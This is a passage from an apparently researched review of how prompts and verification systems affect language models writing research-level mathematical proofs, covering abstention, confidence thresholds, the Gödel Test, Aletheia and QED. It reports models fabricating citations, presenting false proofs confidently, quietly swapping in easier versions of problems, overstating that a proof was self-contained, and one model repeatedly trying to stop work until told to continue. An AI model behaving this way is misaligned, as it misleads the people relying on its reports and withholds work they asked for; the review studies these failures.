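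Which model is better depends on the use. A reader who will look up every reference loses little from a false one and might prefer Sonnet, while someone who will not check may prefer a model that gives no answer half the time. Topaz and colleagues pooled the results of two prompts, so their comparison is between models, not instructions.

Their results also show that a reference to a real paper can still list the wrong authors. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76.6%. But Opus gave the right authors for 78.7% of these papers and Sonnet for only 28.7%. When the authors were wrong, the models typically got the first one right and made up the others.

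None of these studies measured whether the cited paper contains the theorem. In a proof, that matters far more than a wrong co-author, which does little harm if the reader can still find the paper. Topaz and colleagues leave this question to future work. Naboulsi had planned to count real works cited for claims they do not support, but the judge was instructed not to assess support, and the count was zero. These experiments therefore cannot show whether an instruction reduces unsupported citations or merely replaces invented papers with irrelevant ones.

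### Instructions to admit failure

Some experiments on abstention use mathematics, but well below research level. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tests small reasoning models on mathematics problems altered so that they have no answer. The full method combines guidance in words with a way of ending the reasoning early. One variant keeps only the guidance, so it can be compared fairly directly with the unmodified model.

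| Model | Correctly abstains | Gives an invented answer | Keeps reasoning without settling | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 43.3% | 27.8% → 18.3% | 55.3% → 38.4% | 61.9% → 61.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 49.7% | 25.0% → 16.2% | 53.9% → 34.2% | 69.7% → 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 73.6% | 16.6% → 13.7% | 36.3% → 12.7% | 60.9% → 62.7% |

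Correct abstention rose by 26 to 29 points, and the models did almost as well as before on problems that do have answers. However, most of the gain came from cases in which the model had been repeating its reasoning without making progress. For Qwen3-8B, invented answers fell by only 3 points. The guidance was also part of a larger method, so a similar sentence in an ordinary prompt might have less effect.

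A careful reader can see that these altered problems are defective. An open problem is well posed, so the model has to detect that its own proof has failed, which is probably harder than detecting a missing condition.

A study by Ren and colleagues (2026), which Naboulsi describes, comes closer to that. It examined correct answers that models had reached by invalid shortcuts, such as guessing the answer and then checking that it fits. Such shortcuts made up 2.2% of the correct answers on easy problems, 28.3% on a middle tier that included olympiad mathematics, and 37.4% on the hardest tier. Ren and colleagues then tried four prompts meant to discourage shortcuts, all of which allowed the model to abstain, and abstention rose from 0% to 27.3%. These were leading models of 2026, so permission to give up doesn't affect only small models. But the prompts also changed several other things, and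 the rise in abstention alone does not show how many valid solutions were lost.

In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain eliminated wrong answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. In the same paper, both scored 100% on a test of 100 questions for which abstaining was always correct. A program that refused every question would have got the same score, so such a test also needs answerable questions.

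*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to the options for answerable questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points. The models' reasoning hardly deteriorated. A separate program failed to find the right answer in the reasoning in 37.0% of cases, up from 34.4% without the added option. In many cases, then, a model had worked out the answer and still chose "Unknown". When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", models chose the meaningless option at nearly the same rate.

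These questions were multiple-choice, and a model writing a proof has no list of options to choose from. But the finding is a reason for caution about treating every abstention as a sign of uncertainty. A model told to "leave blank if unknown" could leave a blank simply because the prompt offers that option.

A comparable experiment on research proofs would not be hard to design. A team could take unpublished solved problems and run each many times under two prompts, identical except that one bans unproved lemmas. Referees who do not know which prompt produced which proof would count correct proofs, invented lemmas and abstentions. The main obstacle is the amount of refereeing, since each problem would need more than one run under each prompt.

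### Penalties and the confidence threshold

Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess largely because training and benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the prompt and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

Suppose the model's answer is right with probability p. Its expected score from answering is

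p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So the expected score is positive exactly when p > t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, which is the case worked out earlier for First Proof's negative scores.

With t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. At 95% confidence, it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the model should answer. At 90%, both choices have an expected score of 0.

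Kalai and colleagues mainly want benchmarks to adopt this scoring. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary use, where the user cannot change the model or the benchmark. Its prompt asks the model for its confidence, describes the payoffs, and appeals to humility and truthfulness.

The rule works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Suppose t is 0.9 and a model is 95% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time. It will answer, expecting to gain half a point each time, but lose 2 points on average, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2. A model that is 80% sure of answers that are right 95% of the time will withhold answers it should give.

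A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Calibration alone isn't enough, because the model also needs to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. For example, a model that gives 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but at t = 0.9 it will never answer, even on questions it would certainly get right.

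Recent evidence on that ability is mixed. Xu and colleagues showed their 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, and asked whether each was real and accurate. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that cannot recognise a false reference cannot reliably follow Naser's instruction to cite only papers it is confident exist. The test did not ask the models for their confidence as a percentage, so it measured recognition rather than calibration.

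Repetition is a more promising signal. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared in only one. Xu and colleagues also found that real references tend to recur. A team could therefore run a prompt three times and keep only the references that recur, without asking the model how sure it is.

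The model's internal activations also contain some information that does not appear in its answers. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. Given one real and one fabricated citation from new questions, the classifier would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. A similar classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. Naboulsi does not conclude that the model knows a citation is fake, but a developer could still use such a signal to make the model abstain, even where its stated confidence is unreliable.

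It is less clear how well this carries over to proofs. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may look nothing alike, and a model may use the same false lemma in every run. Needless abstentions can also repeat. In the experiment with "Unknown", 66% of them recurred in all three reruns.

The threshold is also very demanding on open problems. The best model in Adamczewski and Bloom's test resolved two of 68 conjectures. If a model submitted a proof for all 68 under a threshold of 0.9 and only those two were right, it would score 2 − 66 × 9 = −592. If it always abstained, it would score 0 but lose the two correct proofs. To score 2, it would have to recognise which two proofs were correct and submit only those.

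## Telling the model less: the Gödel Test and UnsolvedMath

A prompt can also influence a model through what it reveals about the problem. A model told which answer its users expect may argue for that answer even if it is wrong, and a model told that the problem is unsolved may give up early. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) withheld their expected answers from GPT-5, which in one case proved a correct bound where their guess was wrong. Chojecki's *UnsolvedMath* (2026) concerns the second risk, that models give up when a problem is called "open". This is plausible, but most of the evidence for it outside that paper is anecdotal.

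### Five conjectures that GPT-5 never saw

Feldman and Karbasi wanted conjectures that a strong student could settle within a day but that no existing paper answers. They wrote five in their own field, submodular maximization, which means choosing the most valuable set of items under a constraint. A function f that gives each set a value is submodular if f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B) for all sets A and B. This means that an item adds less value the more items someone already has. For example, a tablet adds less value for someone who already owns a computer.

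For each problem in the Gödel Test, the researchers gave the model one or two source papers, described the setting and asked for an algorithm or a bound on how well an algorithm performs. They withheld their own conjecture and any ideas for proving it, though the prompt for Problem 1 named the algorithm to analyse.

| Problem | What the prompt asked about proof | What GPT-5 returned |
|---|---|---|
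| 1. Maximize the sum of two functions, only one of which always grows as items are added | "a mathematically rigorous and well explained proof" | A nearly correct proof of the bound they had conjectured |
| 2. Get close to the best value by exceeding the constraint | Nothing | A nearly correct proof of a different bound from the one they had conjectured |
| 3. Maximize a function that is only approximately submodular | Nothing, then "Provide the full proof" | A generally correct answer, then a longer proof with small slips |
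| 4. Combine two relaxed conditions, each from a different paper | Nothing, then "Provide the full proof" | Known results, then a wrong proof |
| 5. Extend a method from one constraint to two | "the full proof of its approximation guarantee" | The algorithm they had in mind, with a wrong analysis |

None of the prompts mentioned citations, prohibited invented results, offered a way to report failure, or described the problem as open or as a conjecture. Most read like a request from a colleague who assumes the result can be found.

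### What a nearly correct proof gets wrong

Problem 2 shows how good GPT-5's proofs could be and what kind of mistakes they contained. Suppose only certain sets of items are permitted, and we keep adding items to a permitted set until nothing more fits. The size of the final set may depend on the order in which we add them. In a p-system, the largest set we can end up with is at most p times the size of the smallest, whichever items we have to choose from. When p is 1, the system is a matroid, a much-studied kind of constraint.

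The prompt allowed the algorithm to break the constraint to a limited extent by combining several permitted sets, as long as the result was worth at least 1 − ε times the best single permitted set. Feldman and Karbasi wanted to know how few sets would be enough.

GPT-5 used repeated passes of a greedy algorithm, which keeps adding the most valuable item that still fits. Each pass counts only the value not yet obtained. By a known theorem, one pass closes at least 1/(p + 1) of the gap to the best value, so at most p/(p + 1) of the gap remains. After ℓ passes, the gap is at most (p/(p + 1))^ℓ of the best value, which is no more than ε once ℓ reaches ln(1/ε) / ln((p + 1)/p), rounded up.

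The withheld conjecture was that the logarithm of 1/ε to base p + 1, rounded up, would be enough. For ε = 1/8, meaning that the algorithm must reach 87.5% of the best value, the two formulas give:

| p | Passes under the withheld conjecture | Passes under GPT-5's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |

Feldman and Karbasi concluded that GPT-5's formula made more sense, because a larger p allows more awkward constraints and should require more passes. They describe its answer as refuting their conjecture, but the bound alone doesn't do that, since proving that 16 passes are enough does not prove that one is too few.

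A small example, which is not in the study, completes the refutation. Suppose cameras A and B compete for one mount, while camera C has its own. A covers a hall of 100 square metres and a cupboard of one, B covers a yard of 100, and C covers only the hall. The greedy algorithm picks A first. B then no longer fits and C adds nothing, so the total stays at 101 square metres, whereas B and C together would cover 200. This constraint is a matroid, so it also meets the looser requirement for p = 7. Under the conjecture, one pass should then reach at least 87.5% of the best value, but the algorithm reaches only 50.5%.

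GPT-5's proof did contain a false step. It inserted e^(−ℓ/(p + 1)) between (p/(p + 1))^ℓ and ε, and claimed that this term was also at most ε. With p = 1, ε = 1/8 and three passes (ℓ = 3), the term is about 0.22, which is larger than 0.125. Deleting it repairs the proof, because (p/(p + 1))^ℓ is at most ε anyway.

GPT-5 then wrongly described a result in one of the attached papers as sharper than its own. For p = 1, its exact formula matches the paper's result, but GPT-5 compared the paper with a looser version of the formula, which gives five passes instead of three for ε = 1/8. An expert can fix both slips in a minute, but a program that accepts only flawless proofs would reject the whole answer.

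The mistakes on Problems 1 and 3 were similar. In Problem 1, GPT-5 relied on a "standard mask bound". Feldman and Karbasi knew of no bound with that name, although the fact it was meant to support is true and well known. A reader who searched for the name would probably have found nothing and might have rejected a sound step. GPT-5 also described the proof as self-contained, although the proof mostly explained how to adapt an existing one.

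In Problem 3, GPT-5's first answer skipped so many steps that even experts would have found it hard to follow. When asked for the full proof, the model wrote a much more detailed one. Feldman and Karbasi take this as a sign that prompting has a substantial effect, but the evidence is weak because the model had already answered once and they ran no comparison without the request.

### How the failed proofs went wrong

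Problem 4 concerned functions that are only approximately submodular and approximately monotone (a monotone function never falls when items are added). Two attached papers each dealt with one of these relaxations, and Feldman and Karbasi hoped for a guarantee that used both.

GPT-5 first listed known results, including a guarantee that ignored one of the two conditions. These results were true but did not answer the question. The researchers then repeated the prompt, but also asked for a guarantee that improves smoothly with both conditions, along with the full proof. After nearly 12 minutes, GPT-5 returned an elegant formula that looked convincing because it agreed with the published results in the extreme cases.

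The proof was wrong. One crucial step used a theorem about submodular functions that fails for approximately submodular ones. Another inequality was also doubtful, and GPT-5 seems to have tried to justify it, but the justification it gave was for a different inequality. The formula might still be true.

With the stronger request, the model gave a false proof instead of a true but unhelpful answer. The researchers added two requests at once, including the demand for a full proof, and ran each prompt only once, so they cannot show which request caused the change, or whether either did.

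Problem 5 was to find a method that works under two matroid constraints at once. GPT-5 proposed essentially the algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind. GPT-5's analysis compares the algorithm's choices with the best solution, removing items from that solution as the algorithm adds its own. With two constraints, each addition can force out two items, but GPT-5 counted only one removal. If the best solution has ten items, four may remain after three rounds, while GPT-5's count gives seven.

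After studying this failure, Feldman and Karbasi concluded that the problem was harder than they had thought, and they no longer had a clear conjecture for it. They had asked for a complete proof that nobody knew how to write, and GPT-5's response was presented as one. The response also included a claim that a contention resolution scheme would give a better guarantee, but they knew of no such scheme for these functions.

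"Gödel Test" reports that the wrong proofs for Problems 4 and 5 seemed plausible until they were checked closely. A ban on fabricated citations would have prevented none of the main errors, because GPT-5 was given the source papers and its worst mistakes came from using real results where they do not apply. A rule aimed at such errors would have to make the model list the conditions of each theorem and check them one by one.

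"Gödel Test" cannot establish a success rate because it covers only five conjectures and one model, and the two graders wrote the questions themselves. Feldman and Karbasi acknowledge that the sample is too small for this. They also cannot guarantee that the conjectures were new.

### Whether hiding the conjecture helped

If the prompt for Problem 2 had included the false conjecture, GPT-5 might have tried to prove it. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests for this by altering theorems so that they are false and asking models to prove them. All the models accepted false statements substantially more often when they could not solve the original problem. Most also did so more often on proofs than on questions with a final answer, by up to 22.5% for Qwen3-235B.

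The danger is probably greater with research problems, because they are difficult and require proofs. But ChatGPT 5.1 contradicted a false premise in the eight-prompt study, so the failure is not inevitable. Feldman and Karbasi never ran Problem 2 with the conjecture included, so they cannot say whether hiding it changed the result.

Hiding the target also has a drawback. In Problem 4, GPT-5 could give known results because the prompt did not say what would count as an improvement. A team could avoid this by stating what a new result must beat without revealing the team's own guess. For example, the prompt could ask for a guarantee better than the published one whenever the function is partly monotone.

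### Later models in the same field

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models have contributed to harder work in this area. The closest parallel to the Gödel Test is in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), where a researcher gave Google's model a paper and asked it to find any open question there and solve it. The model refuted a conjecture about items that arrive one at a time and must be shared among several people. Its counterexample had three items and two people, and it calculated the expected gains over all six orders of arrival. The researchers checked the arithmetic themselves. They had also told the model to be rigorous and check its answers thoroughly, but they do not give the wording of that instruction.

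By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with a problem close to Problem 5. *Simple and Almost Non-Adaptive 1/2-Approximation for Matroid Prophet Inequalities* (2026) concerns choosing items as they arrive, without knowing what will come later. A human author suggested combining a framework from the paper with a fixed-point argument, and the model helped develop the proof for any number of matroid constraints. Feldman and Karbasi thought GPT-5 could not combine techniques, although here a person proposed the combination.

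Two papers published in the autumn credit language models with more independent steps. In *Submodular Maximization over Bipartite Perfect Matchings and Matroid Intersection Bases* (2026), GPT was largely responsible for a theorem that simplified the rest of a proof. During a long automated search, GPT-5.6 Sol found the example that *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2026) uses to establish new limits on what algorithms can achieve.

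These cases leave little doubt that models have improved since GPT-5. But all four are published successes, with different amounts of human help, so they don't show how often models succeed.

### Dividing an attempt into stages

UnsolvedMath is a collection of 1,146 open or historically important problems, including 632 from Erdős. They range from problems considered tractable to the Millennium Prize Problems. Unlike the Gödel Test's conjectures, many of these problems are famous, such as the Riemann hypothesis, so a model may identify one as open even if the prompt omits this.

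Chojecki's evaluation, which also used models from 2025, divides each attempt, called an episode, into stages. The model searches the literature, proposes an approach, tries to prove lemmas and checks its own work. It may also write a formal proof. Each episode has a fixed budget. The evaluator plants flawed proofs to test whether the model can detect errors.

This design can be informative even when the model fails to solve the problem, as it usually will with famous ones. A model might find the right papers but propose a hopeless approach, or prove a useful lemma but miss a gap in its argument. The evaluator knows where each planted error is and can use those locations as a small answer key. The test also needs sound proofs, just as a test of abstention needs answerable questions.

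The optional formal proof gives stronger evidence of correctness, but it also tests a separate skill. As Adamczewski points out, a model may find a correct argument and fail to formalize it.

A model may also adjust its work to a fixed budget if it is told what the budget is. When Adamczewski and Bloom tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, they did not know its prices, so their harness calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The model paced its work by that figure, and they warn that it might have behaved differently if it had been given its true remaining budget.

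GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 Erdős conjectures tested, disproving one and proving the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none.

### Does the word "open" make a model give up?

Chojecki reports that models do worse, or refuse, when a prompt labels a problem open, and that asking them to test a given approach works better. Removing the label withholds information about the problem's history, while supplying an approach gives the model mathematical help and makes the task easier. If a team does both and results improve, the approach alone may explain the improvement.

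Difficulty is another confounder, as in the eight-prompt study, because open problems are usually harder than solved ones. A fair test would give models the same unpublished solved problems with and without the label. It would count refusals and false proofs separately, because removing the label could turn refusals into either correct proofs or convincing false ones.

Scientific American reports that a basic language model given an unsolved problem will either call it too hard or invent a nonsensical solution or citation. In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Goedecke (2026) emphasises giving up. He writes that a model asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis will not try, and that during the search that led to a cryptographic breakthrough, Claude Mythos kept trying to stop until people told it to continue. He does not report how often models give up. Telling a model to continue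 also gives it more time to work, which could help even if the instruction does not change the model's estimate of its own abilities.

The best-known anecdote is about the unit distance problem, which asks how to place points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model found better arrangements than the one Erdős had thought was essentially the best. The mathematician Xiao Ma then got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, Ma's only real hints were telling the model that a disproof was already known, asking it for a few profound ideas, and asking it to expand one of them.

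This shows that the public model could produce the argument with fairly little help, but not that being told the problem was solved made the difference. The prompt also included the word "disproof", which gave away the direction of the answer when many mathematicians had probably been trying to find a proof. In one matched run, the model could have been told only that the problem had been settled, and in another, nothing about its status.

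Some researchers don't allow the model to give up. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a large collection of research-level problems, includes a prompt that forbids the model to conclude that a problem is "open" or "unknown". The prompt says that a confident, complete attempt that turns out to be wrong is "exactly what is wanted here", though it also asks the model to be honest about which steps it has proved and which it has assumed. This makes sense for collecting attempts to study, but it removes the model's most useful warning for someone who wants a reliable proof.

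A controlled experiment on a related kind of label suggests that its effect varies by model. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs sound engineering problems with flawed versions that have no valid solution. One set of runs added a warning to check the problem statement and not solve a flawed problem. These runs also let the model answer "flawed" instead of "cannot solve", so they differed from the other runs in two ways.

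With the warning, Claude Opus 5 rejected the flawed problem in all nine pairs, up from three. But five models also rejected sound problems more often when warned. A model succeeds on a pair if it solves the sound problem and rejects the flawed one. By that measure, the warning raised Opus 5's score from two pairs to nine and lowered GPT-5.5's from seven to four. An open problem isn't a flawed one, so these results don't carry over directly. They suggest that a warning about a problem's status could help one model and hurt another, which is a reason to test the label on each model separately.

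Models in late 2026 may also need less encouragement than these anecdotes suggest. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of finding a complete proof or counterexample before attempting each of 100 open conjectures. Its estimates were much too high, but it succeeded more often on the conjectures it had rated more likely to be solved. A team with a limited budget could therefore use such estimates to decide which problems to try first, without trusting the percentages.

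## Systems that require a source for every claim

A harness can enforce a ban on invented theorems by checking the finished answer and sending it back if it breaks the rule. Such checks seem to work fairly well against citations of papers that don't exist. They work less well against real theorems that are misapplied, and they don't catch a misread question unless the builders add a separate check.

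Requiring sources without checking them could lead models to invent more citations. In Naboulsi's experiment, post-trained models fabricated more citations when asked to provide them. The models were not asked for proofs, but requiring a reference for every step is similar to asking for citations.

### A pipeline that had to cite

*Can a Lightweight Automated AI Pipeline Solve Research-Level Mathematical Problems?* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest of these systems. The system adapts a pipeline that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang designed for olympiad problems, in which a model writes a proof and then verifies and refines it. It uses newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and prompts rewritten for university-level mathematics. It also requires the model to give a specific reference for every non-trivial claim and explain the source's role in the argument.

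The rule was meant to fix a problem in earlier pipelines, which often stated theorems without context. Even a true theorem is hard to check if the reader doesn't know its source. But Meng and colleagues do not say whether anything in the pipeline looked up the references, and they report no runs without the rule.

The first tests of the pipeline used exercises from *Categories and Sheaves*, a graduate textbook by Masaki Kashiwara and Pierre Schapira. The proofs were correct and cited the right sections of the book. One exercise used the term "left exact", which has more than one meaning, and the pipeline based its proof on the textbook's definition. The citation rule may have helped, since a model looking for a source in the book would also come across the definition, but a research problem usually has no such book.

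The pipeline also solved all 12 problems in two sets from the International Congress of Chinese Mathematicians. These problems were at the level of a university student contest, and the team checked the solutions. A third set included famous conjectures, which the pipeline failed to solve, as the team expected.

On 9 February 2026, four days before First Proof published its answers, the team ran the pipeline on all ten problems in First Proof's first batch. Within minutes it had produced ten solutions, all presented as correct. The team had time to check only one thoroughly, the solution to Problem 4, which took hours. They argued that the other nine were probably right too, because the pipeline's output on the famous conjectures had tended to include statements of its limits, while these solutions were presented with confidence.

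### The altered Problem 4

The solution they checked answers a different question. Problem 4 is about monic polynomials (those whose highest power of x has coefficient 1) with only real roots. It defines a quantity Φ that grows as the roots crowd together, and a way of combining two polynomials p and q of degree n into a third, p ⊞ q. It then asks whether this inequality always holds:

1/Φ(p ⊞ q) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q)

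Abouzaid and colleagues define Φ with a sum inside the brackets and square the result for each root. Meng and colleagues print a product inside the brackets and square the total. If λ₁, ..., λₙ are the roots, the two definitions are:

- First Proof: Φ(p) = Σᵢ ( Σⱼ 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) )²
- The pipeline paper: Φ(p) = ( Σᵢ Πⱼ 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) )²

In both, j runs over all the roots except the i-th.

The pipeline's counterexample uses polynomials of degree 1, which have a single root, so there are no values of j to include. The altered definition takes a product over j, and a product of no factors is 1. Φ is therefore 1 for p, q and p ⊞ q, and the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 2, which is false. First Proof's definition uses a sum over j, which is 0 when there are no terms, so Φ is 0 for all three polynomials and each side of the inequality involves dividing by zero. The counterexample fails under this definition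 whether we leave 1/0 undefined or treat it as infinite, since the inequality would then become ∞ ≥ ∞.

A degree-2 example, which is in neither paper, shows how the two definitions differ. Let p have roots 0 and 3, and let q have roots 0 and 4. First Proof's formula for combining them gives x² − 7x + 6, which has roots 1 and 6. For two roots at distance d, the correct Φ is 1/d² + 1/d², so 1/Φ is d²/2. The distances are 3 for p, 4 for q and 5 for the combination, so the values of 1/Φ are 4.5, 8 and 12.5. Since 4.5 + 8 = 12.5, the inequality holds with equality. Under the altered definition, the two products are 1/d and −1/d, so Φ is 0 and 1/Φ is undefined.

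The pipeline itself showed that this happens for every polynomial of degree 2 or more with distinct roots. That result should have been a warning, because nobody would pose a research question about the reciprocal of a quantity that is zero in all but the most trivial case.

The official answer is that the inequality is true. The mathematician Dimitri Shlyakhtenko had conjectured it, and Jorge Garza Vargas, Nikhil Srivastava and Zack Stier proved it. They put the inner sums for a polynomial into a vector, whose squared length is Φ, and study how the vectors for p and q determine the one for p ⊞ q. This gives, for any a and b that are not negative,

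(a + b)² Φ(p ⊞ q) ≤ a² Φ(p) + b² Φ(q).

Now set a = 1/Φ(p) and b = 1/Φ(q). The right-hand side becomes 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q) = a + b. Dividing both sides by a + b and then by Φ(p ⊞ q) gives the inequality in the question.

First Proof did not change the question after the pipeline had run. The solution that Abouzaid and colleagues had encrypted on 5 February already uses the sums. Meng and colleagues do not say how the altered formula got into their paper, so either the model or a person copying the problem could have made the mistake.

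The citation rule could hardly have caught the error in the formula, because the counterexample takes almost nothing from the literature. It uses a standard series expansion and some arithmetic, and each step is correct for the formula as printed. A rule about sources applies to what a proof takes from other work and doesn't test whether the proof answers the right question. Lean would also have accepted the counterexample if somebody had formalised the altered statement. Comparing the printed formula with the original would have exposed the error in a minute.

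The mistake also undermines the argument about the other nine solutions. The only solution the team checked in detail gave the wrong answer to First Proof's question, so the pipeline's confidence is weak evidence that the rest are correct.

### Aletheia before and after web search

Another system, Aletheia, is a research agent that Feng, Trinh and colleagues built at Google DeepMind on a version of the Gemini Deep Think model and described in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026). It returned no answer to Problem 4 in either of two runs, which is more useful to a mathematician than a confident refutation of a true statement.

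Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical language. Its Generator writes a solution, and its Verifier checks it. If the Verifier finds a fault, a Reviser corrects the solution and the process repeats. It ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit.

Feng and colleagues separated checking from writing because they had noticed that a model could spot flaws in its finished answer that it had missed while writing it. They offer two possible explanations. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or a long chain of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer may make the answer look better supported than it is. A checker that doesn't see the reasoning avoids the second problem.

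The limit on attempts lets Aletheia abstain. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer answers for greater accuracy, because experts have little time to check them.

They also ran Deep Think without Aletheia's loop on 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem. This is some evidence for the loop, since both systems used the same underlying model. But the choice of problems favours Aletheia, because Deep Think could at best equal its score. The comparison also doesn't count false references.

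Feng and colleagues report that the model often invented sources before they gave it web search. In one example, they asked about a property of a particular knot, and the model derived its answer from "Theorem 3.1" of a 2013 journal article that does not exist. It supplied two authors, a title, a volume and page numbers for the article.

Internet access alone did not stop the model from inventing references. It invented far fewer titles and authors after the developers also trained it extensively to use search and browsing. Like the audit by Xu and colleagues, this result suggests that a model with a search engine may not check its references.

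The remaining errors were harder to spot. In answer to a question about the divisors of whole numbers, the trained model cited a real 1976 paper by János Galambos for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain. The claimed result was that in almost every whole number, each prime factor after the first few is larger than the product of all the smaller ones, as in 2 × 3 × 7 × 43, where 7 is more than 2 × 3 and 43 is more than 2 × 3 × 7.

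A program that looks up titles and authors would have flagged the knot reference but not the one to Galambos. A team that counted only fabricated citations would therefore record a large improvement and miss the errors that replaced them. Feng and colleagues give no counts for either kind, so it is unclear whether the total number of bad citations fell much.

The Verifier did not reliably catch misread questions. Feng and colleagues report that when a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would immediately see that it was unintended. In the run on Erdős problems, 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers addressed an unintended reading.

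### QED checks the problem as well as the proof

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, treat changing the problem as a failure that needs its own check. Before and during their work on QED, an open-source system, they tested coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on research-level proofs and noted what went wrong. They designed the system around seven failures.

| Failure | What QED does about it |
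|---|---|
| A model accepts the mistakes in its own proof | Separate sessions write and check the proof, and the checker sees only the problem and the proof |
| It invents theorems or misquotes real ones | Each citation must include the exact statement, which the checker compares with the source |
| It skips the hardest step with words such as "clearly" | The model must tag the difficult original steps and write them out in full |
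| It abandons its plan when a step is difficult | One agent plans the proof and another carries out the plan |
| A checker with too many tasks misses serious errors | QED checks the problem, citations and structure first, and the individual steps afterwards |
| It changes the problem to make it easier | The checker compares the claim in the proof with the original problem word by word |
| One model's blind spots limit the whole system | Several models can write proofs in parallel |

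QED first compares the proof with the original problem. If the proof has changed a quantifier, added an assumption, weakened the conclusion or covered only a special case, QED rejects it without checking the reasoning. Such changes are common. In early First Proof tests, for instance, Abouzaid and colleagues found that models often replaced Question 3 with a related question that mathematicians had already answered.

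This check would probably have caught the altered formula in Problem 4 if the model had made the change. But if a person had miscopied the formula before the run, QED would have compared the proof with the wrong copy and found no difference. So somebody still has to compare the input with the published problem.

For every citation, the checker has to confirm that:

- the web address works;
- the title and authors are correct;
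- the source contains the statement at the place given;
- the proof quotes it word for word;
- the proof applies it correctly, with all its conditions met.

The checks on the address, title and authors are meant to catch fabricated citations like the one in the knot example. Looking up the statement would catch the reference to Galambos. The check on conditions is meant to catch errors like GPT-5's in the Gödel Test, where the model applied a theorem about submodular functions to functions that are only approximately submodular.

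A model could try to avoid the source requirement by calling a claim standard and giving no reference. QED makes that harder by requiring the proof to list its intermediate claims as a tree, with the main theorem at the root. The checker then confirms that the proof settles each claim. It also looks for difficult steps that the model did not tag and rejects vague words such as "obviously" in the tagged ones. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's search for similar phrases found the flaw in only four of their eight proofs, so the tree is probably a more important safeguard than the rule against vague words.

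When a proof fails on a hard problem, another agent decides whether to correct the proof, revise the plan or start again with a new plan. The checkers' reports inform the next attempt, so QED can use a reported rule violation to improve a proof as well as to reject it.

### How much QED's results prove

An and colleagues tested QED on 18 research projects from seven experts or expert groups. Each contained one or more problems that, as far as the experts knew, nobody had solved. QED solved five projects without human guidance, at a cost of about $50 to $1,000 each. The experts judged the results original and correct, and compared three of them to work in established specialist journals.

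With GPT-5.5 as the checker, QED examined 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. The experts also accepted all 17, which is encouraging for a mathematician deciding whether a proof deserves a day's reading.

Still, 17 is a small number. If one in ten of the proofs QED accepts were wrong, 17 in a row would be correct about one time in six. Several of the 17 probably came from the same projects, so they may also be less varied than they look. An and colleagues do not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, so QED may avoid false acceptances partly by rejecting correct proofs.

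They also tested QED with parts removed on two probability problems that the full system had solved. For comparison, they gave each problem to GPT-5.5 Pro five times, with a single request each time, and none of the ten attempts produced a complete proof.

Without the required citation format, the model stopped stating the cited results precisely. In some attempts it misstated a theorem and so applied it invalidly. In others the step was correct but explained too briefly for an expert to check easily. The instruction about how to cite does seem to have affected the mathematics here, because a model that must write out a theorem in full is less likely to misstate it.

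Without the separate citation check, one attempt relied on a theorem found only in unpublished research notes. Similarly, Abouzaid and colleagues report that in First Proof's early tests, GPT-5.2 Pro answered Question 1 by citing a note on the question-setter's website. It claimed that the note contained a detailed proof, but the note had only a very short sketch. Both sources were real, so searching for their titles would not have revealed the problem.

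When An and colleagues removed the tags for difficult steps, the model worked out the easier half of the argument in detail and only sketched the harder half. This suggests that the tags help direct the model's effort to the difficult steps.

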